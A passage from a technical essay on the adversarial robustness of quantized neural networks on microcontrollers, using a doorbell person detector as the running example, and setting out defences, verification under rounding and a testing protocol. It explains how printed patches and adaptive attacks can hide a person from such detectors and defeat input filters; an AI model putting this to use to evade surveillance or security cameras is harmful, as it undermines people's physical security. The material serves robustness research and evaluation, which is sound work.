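The untargeted patch remained effective on every 8-bit network. It can change a pixel by a hundred grid steps or more, far too much for rounding at the input to erase. Differences of a few percentage points between columns may mean little, because an unrotated patch on the 8-bit ResNet-56 succeeded 78.47% of the time in one experiment and 85.78% in another, apparently under the same conditions.

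The drop for the targeted patch is too large to dismiss in this way, but low precision probably did not cause it. On VGG-16, the targeted patch succeeded 39.65% of the time at 8 bits and 63.76% at 5 bits. If lower precision weakened the patch, it should have succeeded less often at 5 bits.

The float and 8-bit networks probably differed in their training as well as their precision, since Guesmi and colleagues used quantization-aware training for most of their tests. The gradients they computed for patches had a cosine similarity of 0.28 between the two networks. In *AERIAL*, where the float and 8-bit versions shared most of their training, the similarity for ordinary signals was above 0.99. A patch that has to produce one particular answer may depend more on details that change with training.

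It is unclear which set of results applies to a person detector, because hiding a person requires one particular wrong answer, "no person", which is also the only wrong answer available. Guesmi and colleagues inserted all their patches digitally, so their experiments don't show how printing, light or a camera would affect the patches.

### Patches in front of a real camera

Physical patches can hide people from larger detectors. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) introduced a patch of about 40×40 cm and tested it on video of people holding it. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches during normal activities, and the detector failed to detect the volunteers. The effect was strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres.

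An attacker can make a patch work from different positions by optimizing its average effect over many random sizes, rotations and placements. The Google Adversarial Patch, which Guesmi and colleagues used for their targeted tests, is optimized this way. But according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a system that scales the camera picture to a square also scales the patch, which makes the patch much less effective.

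This problem should be severe at 96×96 pixels. With a 60-degree lens, the picture covers a width of about 1.7 metres at a distance of 1.5 metres, so a 40 cm patch is about 22 pixels wide. At 5 metres the patch is about 7 pixels wide, too small to show a detailed pattern. Doorbells often have wider lenses, and a 120-degree lens would shrink the patch to about 7 pixels at 1.5 metres.

The detectors in these physical studies also have a different task from the doorbell's network. They draw a box around each person, and the patch has to suppress its wearer's box. The doorbell's network gives one answer for the whole picture, so the patch would have to outweigh all other evidence of a person, including other visitors. But one striking pattern may more easily change a small network's answer.

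Physical tests on microcontroller-sized person detectors seem to be lacking, for both full-precision and integer models. A printed patch that still changes pixels by dozens of quantization steps in the camera image should easily survive 8-bit rounding. Distance, lens angle and lighting will probably affect its success more than the conversion to integers does.

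## Whether defences and proofs survive conversion to integers

A manufacturer might harden the doorbell's float model against attacks, or prove that small changes to certain pictures can't alter how it classifies them. Both are done before the model is converted to integers, but the doorbell runs the integer model.

### Training on adversarial pictures

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst nearby version of each picture:

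minimize over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is the loss, y is the correct label and δ is the change to picture x. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so the usual method runs PGD on each batch of pictures and trains on the altered pictures. With ten PGD steps, each training step takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. This training doesn't make the finished network larger or slower, which suits microcontrollers.

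Costa and Pinto used a perturbation budget of 0.008, about two grid steps, and ten PGD steps. They hardened the float model before quantizing it. They also tried ensemble adversarial training, which trains on adversarial images generated with other networks, and defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. The table gives the person detector's accuracy, with attacks computed on the float version of each network.

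| Training | Ordinary, float | Ordinary, 8-bit | AutoAttack, float | AutoAttack, 8-bit | Carlini-Wagner L∞, float | Carlini-Wagner L∞, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.3% | 91.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| PGD | 78.7% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% | 25.4% | 42.6% |
| Ensemble | 74.9% | 74.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Distillation | 82.9% | 82.9% | 68.4% | 69.7% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

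PGD training lowered the float detector's accuracy on unperturbed inputs by 12.6 points, and conversion to integers lowered it very little further. The training raised accuracy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of one grid step, from almost zero to about 80% in both the float and integer versions. Ensemble training lowered accuracy on unperturbed inputs even more and did not protect against these attacks.

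The hardened detector seems to do better under AutoAttack than without it, which can't be right. AutoAttack changed only 7.4% of the input values on average. If pictures stayed unchanged when the attack failed to fool the detector, it succeeded on about 7% of the pictures in the attack test, and the detector's accuracy on the whole set of attack-test pictures was about 86% before the attack. The same calculation for the hardened CIFAR-10 network gives 82.0%, very close to its published 82.2%. The person pictures in the attack test were therefore probably easier than the full test set, unless the tested network came from a different training run.

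The float model's 25.4% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack may also overstate its robustness. The attack changed 74.6% of the values on average, which is exactly the share of pictures that the model then got wrong, so it probably returned the other 25.4% of pictures unchanged when its ten iterations ran out. A longer search might have lowered the accuracy. The largest change in a picture averaged about five grid steps, well beyond the two that the network had trained against.

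At 8 bits, the share of pictures classified correctly rose by 17 percentage points to 42.6%. This is not evidence that conversion strengthened the defence, because some minimum-norm adversarial pictures usually stop fooling the network after conversion anyway.

DeepFool gives an even more misleading result, because it makes hardening look harmful. The hardened 8-bit detector scored 43.6% on DeepFool's images, and the undefended one scored 69.9%. But DeepFool needed an average L2 change of 2.80 to fool the hardened float model, compared with 0.22 for the undefended one. The typical change per value therefore rose from a third of a grid step to more than four steps, so rounding no longer erased it. Costa and Pinto give the same explanation. With hardening, the share of the float model's accuracy loss that carried over to 8 bits rose from 0.25 to 0.54 for person detection, and from 0.11 to 0.54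 for CIFAR-10.

### What counted as a successful defence

Costa and Pinto conclude that whenever a defence works on the float model, it also works on the integer versions. They call a defence successful against an attack if accuracy stays within 20 points of the undefended model's ordinary accuracy. For person detection, the threshold is 71%.

This rule applies to each attack separately, but an attacker needs only one that works. The distilled 8-bit detector kept 88.5% accuracy under the L2 form of Square and 4.5% under Carlini-Wagner. By this rule, distillation succeeded against the first attack, although the second defeated it almost completely.

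The experiment was also unlikely to produce a counterexample, because both the transferred gradient attacks and the direct Square and Boundary attacks tend to make the 8-bit model look more robust than it is. The distilled detector probably shows this effect, scoring 88.5% under Square at 8 bits and 54.5% in floating point. Costa and Pinto credit this gain to quantization and distillation together, but a better explanation is that Square failed to find adversarial inputs that exist for the 8-bit model.

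Under the L2 form of the Square attack, the hardened CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 63.5% in floating point to 54.0% at 8 bits and 44.5% at 16 bits, but this drop doesn't show that conversion damaged the defence. The budget was 1.0, yet the average L2 change was 2.23 at 8 bits and 7.87 at 16 bits, so the integer versions faced changes well over the limit.

The conclusion probably still holds for post-training quantization to 8 bits. Under direct PGD, Li and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network lost no robustness at 8 bits or even at 4. However, Costa and Pinto cite an earlier study by Song and colleagues in which adversarially trained networks became more vulnerable below 5 bits.

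### Cleaning the picture before classifying it

Some defences try to remove the attack from the image without changing the network. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image with a small filter, and it can run on chips with suitable signal-processing instructions. Pixel Defend uses a second network to rebuild the image so that it looks more like the training data. That network has more than two million parameters, too many for the microcontrollers in the study.

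Feature Squeezing appears to work very well on the two sets of smaller pictures. With it, the 8-bit person detector kept 95.3% accuracy on pictures generated by AutoAttack and 93.7% on those from L∞ Carlini-Wagner, while the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network kept 70.6% and 71.4% respectively. On the much larger coffee pictures, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.4%.

The person-detection figures are suspicious even without an attack. Feature Squeezing apparently raised accuracy on unattacked pictures from 91.0% to 96.6%, and it is hard to see why smoothing pictures would help a network trained on unsmoothed ones. Different test pictures may account for some of the rise.

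The more serious problem is that Costa and Pinto reused adversarial images made for the undefended networks and never attacked the filter and the network together. For example, suppose nine neighbouring pixels all have the value 100, and the filter replaces the middle one with their median. If an attack raises four pixels to 104, lowers four to 96 and leaves one alone, the median is still 100, so the filter removes the attack. An attacker who includes the filter in the search can raise all nine pixels to 104 instead. The largest change is still four, but the median is now 104, so the whole change reaches the network.

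The second attack may be less efficient, because it has to use patterns that survive smoothing. The filter could therefore provide some protection even against an attacker who knows about it, but a test with old pictures only measures protection against one who doesn't.

Costa and Pinto explain that they made no new adversarial images because defences that clean the input can make gradients useless and give a false sense of security. This is a good reason to use an attack that doesn't need exact gradients. They could have used Square to query the filter and network together, or run PGD with Athalye and colleagues' approximate gradients, which reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% in 2018.

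### Jacobian regularization in a ternary network

Another way to harden a network is to make its scores change more slowly with the input. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of slopes, with one entry for each pair of score and input value. Jacobian regularization squares all these slopes, adds them up and includes the total in the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (∂z_k / ∂x_d)²

Here z_k is the score for class k, x_d is an input value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the correct class leads by 4 and the lead can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, the boundary is at least 2 units away. Halving that rate while keeping the lead doubles the minimum distance. Halving every score halves both the Jacobian and the lead, so the boundary stays where it was. A smaller Jacobian means more robustness only if the lead doesn't shrink as much.

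Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that QKeras, a tool for quantization-aware training, applies Jacobian regularization automatically because it passes each layer's Jacobian backwards during training. They used it to train a network with three-valued weights that needs 410 KB of flash. However, their training loss is ordinary cross-entropy, with no Jacobian term.

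This argument doesn't work. Backpropagation uses the layers' Jacobians in every neural network, because it applies the chain rule, but using a Jacobian to calculate a weight update doesn't penalize it for being large. If the argument were right, their full-precision network would have the same protection, yet they say it has none. *Defensive Quantization*, by contrast, added an explicit penalty on how much each layer amplifies differences in its input.

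*Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* (Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2023) gives the attack results for an earlier version. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Ternary network | MLPerf Tiny ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 85.0% |
| FGSM | 80.8% | 65.6% |
| PGD | 80.8% | 64.1% |
| Square | 73.6% | 65.5% |
| Boundary | 83.8% | 82.9% |

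The attacks used 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. FGSM and PGD could change each picture by at most 0.6 in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. That is 0.15 grid steps per pixel when spread evenly over a 32×32 greyscale picture. DeepFool needed an average L1 change of 3.20 on Costa and Pinto's undefended network, over five times as much, though that network used colour pictures. Accuracy was higher with the Boundary attack than without it, so the attack evidently failed, as it did on Costa and Pinto's person detector.

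The 2025 paper used much larger budgets, 0.3 for FGSM and 32/255 for PGD, both presumably in the L∞ norm. It gives the results only as charts, but Zakariyya and colleagues write that this time the MLPerf Tiny ResNet generally did better on CIFAR-10, with and without an attack. The ternary network still did better on speech commands, and on house numbers under FGSM, PGD and Square.

Some of these attacks remained weak. In the main comparison, Square had 10 iterations, whereas Costa and Pinto gave it at least 1,000. A separate comparison allowed 10,000. The team tested PGD with budgets up to 32/255, but the attack took seven steps of 2/255 each, so it could move a pixel by at most 14/255 from its starting point.

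Neither paper rules out gradient masking or compares direct attacks on the ternary network with attacks transferred from its float version. One version in the 2025 paper also used defensive distillation at a temperature of 50, which divides the scores by 50 before the softmax during training. If the finished network runs without that division, its scores can be large enough to saturate the softmax. Costa and Pinto's distilled detector may have had this problem. Its accuracy was 68.4% under AutoAttack but 0.0% under Carlini-Wagner, whose changes averaged only 1.1 grid steps per value.

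### How a proof can fail after rounding

Unlike a failed attack, formal verification can show that an image has no adversarial example within a given budget. Most verifiers, however, treat the network as a function of real numbers and leave out the integer model's rounding.

A network with two input values is enough to show the problem. Let its "person" score be 0.70 × a and its "no person" score 0.60 × b. The picture has a = b = 0.50, and the budget lets each value change by up to 0.03. The worst an attacker can do is lower a to 0.47 and raise b to 0.53. The scores are then

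person: 0.70 × 0.47 = 0.329

no person: 0.60 × 0.53 = 0.318

"Person" still leads by 0.011, so the guarantee holds for every allowed change. Now suppose the device stores scores between 0 and 6 in 8 bits, which makes each step 6/255, or about 0.0235. The first score is 13.98 steps and the second is 13.52, so both round to 14 and the scores tie. If the program resolves ties in favour of "no person", the proof is wrong for the doorbell.

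This example also shows how large a lead a proof must guarantee. If rounding can change each score by at most e, a lead above 2e is safe. Here e is half a step, so the guaranteed lead needed to exceed 0.0235. In a real network, e must cover the rounding in every layer.

More bits don't always help. The next table leaves the scores unrounded and instead rounds the two weights to grids of different spacing.

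| Spacing of weights | Rounded weights | Worst-case lead | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.011 | Holds |
| 1/4 | 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.088 | Holds |
| 1/8 | 0.75 and 0.625 | 0.021 | Holds |
| 1/16 | 0.6875 and 0.625 | −0.008 | Fails |
| 1/32 | 0.6875 and 0.59375 | 0.008 | Holds |

The guarantee fails at 1/16, although it holds on the coarser grids and on the finer one. At 1/16, the first weight happens to round down and the second up, and both changes help the attacker. *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that a network can be robust at one bit width, vulnerable at a larger one and robust again at a still larger one. It also found that, on a digit classifier, methods for real-valued networks often led to false conclusions about the quantized versions.

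Such failures may be rare at 8 bits. *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* reports relative robustness of 98.6% to 99.7%. If that is the share of guarantees that survive conversion, between 3 and 14 of every 1,000 proofs would fail. Average robustness would fall only slightly, but the manufacturer couldn't rely on any single proof because it wouldn't know which ones had failed.

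*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) also describes quantization errors as rare and hard to predict, but very significant when they occur. Inputs near the decision boundary are especially sensitive. The paper notes that even ordinary floating-point errors can invalidate a proof made for real numbers.

### Proofs about the integer model

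The more direct solution is to verify the integer arithmetic itself. Giacobbe and colleagues translated the quantized network into operations on fixed-length bit strings and gave these to an SMT solver. A guarantee proved this way accounts for every rounding step included in the translation.

If each of the person detector's 27,648 input values can stay the same or move one grid step up or down, the number of possible pictures has more than 13,000 digits, which is far too many to check one by one. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that exact verification is PSPACE-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network. But they also made solver-based verification up to a thousand times faster, using simplifications that keep it exact.

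Interval bounds are cheaper. Take the example neuron from the opening section, with input integers of 182 and 128, weights of −43 and 91, and a bias of 1,275. If each input can move by one grid step, the accumulator lies between

183 × (−43) + 127 × 91 + 1,275 = 4,963

and

181 × (−43) + 129 × 91 + 1,275 = 5,231

Dividing by 600 gives 8.27 and 8.72, which round to 8 and 9. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the output must be 8 or 9 whatever the attacker does. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and repeats the calculation. If the correct class's lowest possible final score is above the rival class's highest, the guarantee holds for the integer model.

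However, the ranges can become too wide, because the method treats each neuron's worst case separately, although no single picture may cause all of them at once. It can therefore fail to prove a true guarantee, but it never proves a false one if the arithmetic is modelled correctly. *Quantization-Aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2023) includes such bounds in training so that the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow.

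Kushner and colleagues propose changing the device's arithmetic instead. Their method calculates the most significant digits of each number first and stops once it has enough to make the comparison the network requires. For a ReLU, for example, the sign alone determines whether the output is zero. In their example network, 7.7% of comparisons needed more than the first block of digits. The software is complete but slow, and the special hardware is unfinished, so an ordinary microcontroller can't yet benefit.

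A proof about an integer network still depends on the code that runs the network. If the verifier assumes that 8.5 rounds up and the chip rounds it to 8, the proof applies to a different network from the one on the chip. Yadav found a faulty averaging routine on the Raspberry Pi Pico's chip that changed some outputs by more than ten steps. That fault could invalidate a guarantee even if the verifier had read every weight and scale correctly from the model file.

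## How to test and report the robustness of a deployed integer model

An attack test, like a proof of robustness, can apply to a different program from the one on the chip. The manufacturer should therefore first specify exactly which program the test covers.

Most of the other steps come from work on float models. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, drew up a checklist of mistakes that had made weak defences look strong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, although almost all of the original evaluations had included attacks adapted to the defence. Integer models need some extra steps because of rounding.

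### The program and its attacker

The tester records checksums of the 8-bit file and the float file it came from, the versions of the runtime and its library of routines, and the code that resizes and scales the pictures. The tester also records the version of the attack software, because implementations of the same attack can differ. Costa and Pinto found that the AutoAttack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used package, differed significantly from the original, so they adapted the original instead.

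Most of the search for adversarial pictures has to run on a workstation, because 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 pictures would take about two weeks on the slowest board in *Breaking TinyML*. The finished pictures should still be tested on the board, because its outputs can differ from the workstation's. The setup in the same study would work for this. A second microcontroller imitates the camera's interface, sends each picture to the board and monitors the output pin that signals a detection.

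Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. They note that only one kind of error may matter in malware detection, because nobody gains much from having a harmless program flagged. Similarly, hiding a visitor from a doorbell camera is usually worse than causing a false alarm, so the report should give a separate result for pictures that contain a person.

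The main test should assume that the attacker knows the weights. Carlini and colleagues let a defence rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A doorbell's weights meet neither condition well. *Breaking TinyML* notes that firmware updates are difficult or impossible for many embedded systems, and its surrogate attack reproduced much of a model's behaviour from labels alone. A manufacturer can also report results for weaker attackers, but not in place of the main result.

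### A budget in whole grid steps

The report should state the budget in both pixel units and grid steps, for example "L∞, 8/255, or eight steps". The tester rounds each picture to values the camera can deliver before scoring it. The float model should get the same rounded pictures, or the comparison will mix the effects of rounding the input and converting the model to integers.

Rounding can also make the change to a picture exceed the budget. An L∞ budget of 0.01 is 2.55 steps, so a change of that size rounds to three steps, or 0.0118. Setting the budget to a whole number of steps avoids this if the original picture is on the grid. With an L2 budget, the size of the change needs to be checked after rounding. If an attack changes every value of a 96×96 colour picture by 0.6 of a step, the L2 change is 0.39, but rounding each change to a full step raises it to 0.65.

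The attack should round the picture during the search as well as at the end. If it rounds only at the end, it may return a picture that doesn't fool the model, even though many earlier ones did. Tramèr and colleagues kept any adversarial example that PGD found during the search, whatever the last step produced. For an integer model, the tester can round a copy of the picture at every step, save the copy if it fools the model, and continue the search from the unrounded picture.

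### Four attacks with different weaknesses

Running a package of attacks with its default settings isn't enough to test robustness. *QShield* (Azimi, Prakash et al., 2026) shows this in another field, with image classifiers that combine an ordinary neural network with a quantum circuit. Under attacks with default settings, the hybrid network looked more robust than an ordinary one in 94 of 96 comparisons. Under 30 attacks adapted to the hybrid network, its average advantage in robust accuracy shrank to between 2.7 and 7.2 percentage points.

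Testing an integer model requires at least four kinds of attack, each able to succeed where another fails for technical reasons. PGD and the basic iterative method are too similar to count as two kinds.

PGD through simulated quantization comes first because it uses the most information. The straight-through estimator supplies its gradients, and the difference between the two class scores is a safer loss than one that uses the softmax. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starting points. They say such attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps.

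Approximate gradients alone don't make an attack strong. EMPIR, one of the thirteen broken defences, takes a majority vote among a full-precision network and two networks with 2-bit activations. In its original evaluation, which already used approximate gradients, accuracy was 13.5% under an attack with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities, computed a single loss from the average and ran 100 steps. This attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% with less than a third of the budget.

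If accuracy stays high, the tester can average the gradient over many random shifts of the picture. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 shifts per step against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence whose outputs jump with tiny changes to the input. Accuracy fell from the published 13.1% to 0% for the plain version, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for one trained on adversarial pictures.

The tester should also run a fixed-budget attack on the float model and try the resulting images on the integer model. The attack must use its whole budget and not stop when the float model's label changes. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, but they make an exception for a target that is nearly identical to a model that is easier to attack. This exception applies to an integer model converted from a float model after training.

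Square covers cases where both kinds of gradient mislead. Its patches must change pixels by at least one whole grid step, and it should use the model's scores from before the softmax, where a small loss of confidence is more likely to show. The manufacturer can remove the softmax for the test, since it never changes which class scores highest. AutoAttack allows Square 5,000 queries per picture, but Carlini and colleagues say attacks without gradients sometimes need more than 100,000.

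The label-only attack should start from a valid picture of the other class, such as an empty porch if the original shows a visitor. A picture that PGD has altered with a much larger budget is often a better start, since it is closer to the original. Halving the line between the starting picture and the original eight times finds where the label changes to within one grid step per pixel, because no pixel differs by more than 255 steps. The attack then tries to reduce the difference from the original, and succeeds only if the final rounded picture is within the budget.

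### Counting a picture as robust only if it survives everything

A real attacker needs only one method that works. A picture therefore counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly without an attack and under all four attacks. In symbols,

robust accuracy = average over pictures of min over attacks of c

where c is 1 if the model is still right about that picture under that attack and 0 if it is wrong. "No attack" counts as one of the attacks.

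The table shows an invented test with ten pictures. The model gets the tenth wrong before any attack.

| Picture | PGD | Transferred | Square | Label-only | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | right | right | no |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | wrong | no |
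| 6 | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 7 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 8 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | right | right | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 20% |

The strongest single attack leaves 50% accuracy, but the model classifies only pictures 4 and 7 correctly under all four attacks. Averaging the four accuracies would give 62.5%, more than three times the combined accuracy, which counts only those two pictures as correct.

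Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks and counts an input as correctly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, the combined accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. For one CIFAR-10 defence, the four attacks separately left 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% accuracy. The combined figure was 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% originally reported. The third attack failed completely, since 79.28% is the model's accuracy without any attack.

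The gap between the strongest single attack and the combined count is usually smaller than in the ten-picture example. For most of Croce and Hein's models, it was well under one percentage point. The larger benefit of combining attacks is that the tester needn't know in advance which one will work. On another CIFAR-10 defence, one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD left 89.48% accuracy and the other left 0.00%.

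A comparison between precisions should also test both models with the same kinds of attack. If it tests the 8-bit model on attacks transferred from the float model, it should also test the float model on attacks transferred from the 8-bit model, as *AERIAL* does. Otherwise, the 8-bit model is tested against an extra set of attacks, which can make it look less robust than the float model.

### Signs that the test is broken

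The simplest way to check an attack is to give it a very large budget. An attacker who can change each pixel by 128 grid steps can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so the model can't do better than guessing. With 255 steps, the attacker can replace any picture with any other, such as a visitor with an empty porch, and accuracy must reach zero. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows.

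One of the thirteen defences failed this check in its own paper. It kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, but its inventors took the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence that they had avoided gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. After they removed the unnecessary operations and improved the attack, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell to less than 5%, compared with the 57% originally reported.

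Putting more effort into the attack should not raise its success rate much. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues gradually improved the attack on a defence that uses a group of networks trained to disagree with each other, keeping the perturbation budget at 0.01 throughout.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
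|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| That attack repeated a few times | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps did not lower accuracy below 10%, so it passed the doubling check, but the true robust accuracy was zero. A stable result means only that more steps from the same starting point do not improve this attack.

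A direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one, but Square did worse than transferred attacks on Costa and Pinto's 8-bit models. The tester should compare the two kinds of attack picture by picture, because attacks with equal totals can succeed on different pictures. Where only the transferred attack succeeds, the tester can restart the direct attack from the transferred picture. This guarantees a result at least as good, and how the search then behaves may show why it failed before. Likewise, Square should rarely fool the model on a picture where PGD failed.

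Some faults can be found without comparing attacks. The tester should record how many pictures are unchanged after rounding, which would have exposed ZOO's failure on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model immediately. The tester should also check that the same attack code breaks an undefended float model. For the comparison with random noise, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random changes per picture.

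Carlini and colleagues describe their own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the design of adaptive attacks can't be fully automated. A person therefore still has to examine the images on which the attacks failed and consider what might have made them fail.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose 760 of 1,000 test pictures survive. The standard error of the 76% is

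√(0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000) = 0.0135

or 1.35 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 2.7 points either way. If half of the pictures contain a person and the same share of them survives, the margin for those pictures alone is 3.8 points.

If two models are tested on separate sets of 1,000 pictures, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 3.8 points, so a two-point gap between the float and 8-bit models could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same pictures can detect much smaller differences, because the pictures on which they agree drop out of the comparison.

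Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, the float model is robust on 760 and the 8-bit model on 740. If 35 pictures survive only on the float model and 15 only on the 8-bit model, McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.7% that chance alone would split those 50 pictures at least this unevenly. If the split were 110 to 90, the gap would still be two points, but the probability would be nearly 20%. The report should therefore give the number of pictures that survive only on each model, as well as the two accuracies.

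This test compares two particular files, which may be enough for a manufacturer that ships only one 8-bit model. But a researcher who claims that conversion generally preserves robustness has to repeat the training. Azimi and colleagues warn that differences of a few points in robust accuracy are about as large as the variation between training runs. They also retrained control networks with individual parts removed. Their hybrid network's remaining advantage came from random noise added to its input, and an ordinary network trained with the same noise was just as robust.

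Each training run should produce a float model and the integer model converted from it, and the analysis should compare the two within each run. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for such pairs, needs at least six runs to reach significance at the 5% level. With five runs, the two-sided p-value is at least 2/2⁵, or 6.25%, even if the 8-bit model is worse in every run. With six, it can be as low as 3.1%.

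*AERIAL* shows that a paired analysis can detect differences too small to matter to the user. Rehman and Shafique averaged three training runs for each of nine people, compared the averages within each person, and corrected for multiple comparisons. On the 8-bit ShallowConvNet, the direct attack lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points more than the transferred attack, and the corrected p-value was 0.016.

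### What the report should contain

The settings fit in a short table. The entries here describe an imaginary test of a person detector trained on adversarial pictures.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Checksums of the 8-bit file and its float parent |
| Software | Versions of TensorFlow Lite Micro, CMSIS-NN and the attack package |
| Input | 96×96 colour pictures, whole values from 0 to 255, resizing code attached |
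| Attacker | Knows the weights, alters pixels digitally, wants any wrong answer |
| Budget | L∞, 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight grid steps |
| Effort per picture | PGD: 10 starts of 200 steps; Square: 5,000 queries; label-only: 20,000 queries |
| Checks | 0% accuracy at 255 steps; doubling the effort lowers accuracy by 0.2 points |
| Board | Same label as the workstation on 996 of 1,000 attacked pictures |

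The results table can then be short. Carlini and colleagues prefer a few different, carefully tuned attacks to a long list of similar ones. These figures are also invented.

| Attack | Float, 2 steps | 8-bit, 2 steps | 8-bit, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| PGD, direct | 62.4% | 62.1% | 21.0% |
| PGD, transferred from the other version | 62.9% | 62.8% | 22.3% |
| Square | 66.0% | 67.2% | 30.5% |
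| Label-only | 68.3% | 68.9% | 33.8% |
| All combined | 61.5% | 61.0% | 19.6% |
| All combined, pictures with a person | 58.2% | 57.6% | 16.4% |

At two steps, only the float model withstands the attack on 21 pictures, and only the 8-bit model does on another 16. The gap is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. This is enough to report that conversion changed the measured robustness of this detector very little, but not that it made no difference.

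Later attacks may lower any of these figures. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on more than 120 defended models, allows for this by listing each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known value. A manufacturer can do the same if it publishes the model and a simple script that uses it to classify an image. Carlini and colleagues also recommend publishing both.

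### What each kind of evidence permits

- A rounded picture within the budget that fools the board proves that the deployed model has an adversarial example. No other result can cancel this.
- A high score under transferred attacks alone shows that those particular pictures mostly fail. It permits no claim about an attacker who can search on the 8-bit model.
- A high combined score that passes the checks permits the claim that the listed attacks, with the stated effort, found no more adversarial examples. True robust accuracy may be lower.
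- A small paired difference between the float and 8-bit models permits a claim about those two files. A claim about the conversion method needs several training runs, and preferably several networks.
- Agreement between workstation and board permits the manufacturer to apply the workstation's score to that board with that software.
- A proof about the integer arithmetic rules out adversarial examples within the budget, but only for the pictures it covers. It gives no guarantee for a new visitor.

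The small-budget results do not show that the doorbell resists printed patches. *TRIQDEF* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) reports that quantization weakens pixel-level attacks but gives limited protection against patches.

It is less certain that a model which fails under small, bounded changes will also fail under more realistic attacks. Carlini and colleagues think it almost certainly will, and that is a sensible assumption when choosing a model. But to claim that someone can walk past the doorbell unnoticed, a tester has to print a patch and try it.
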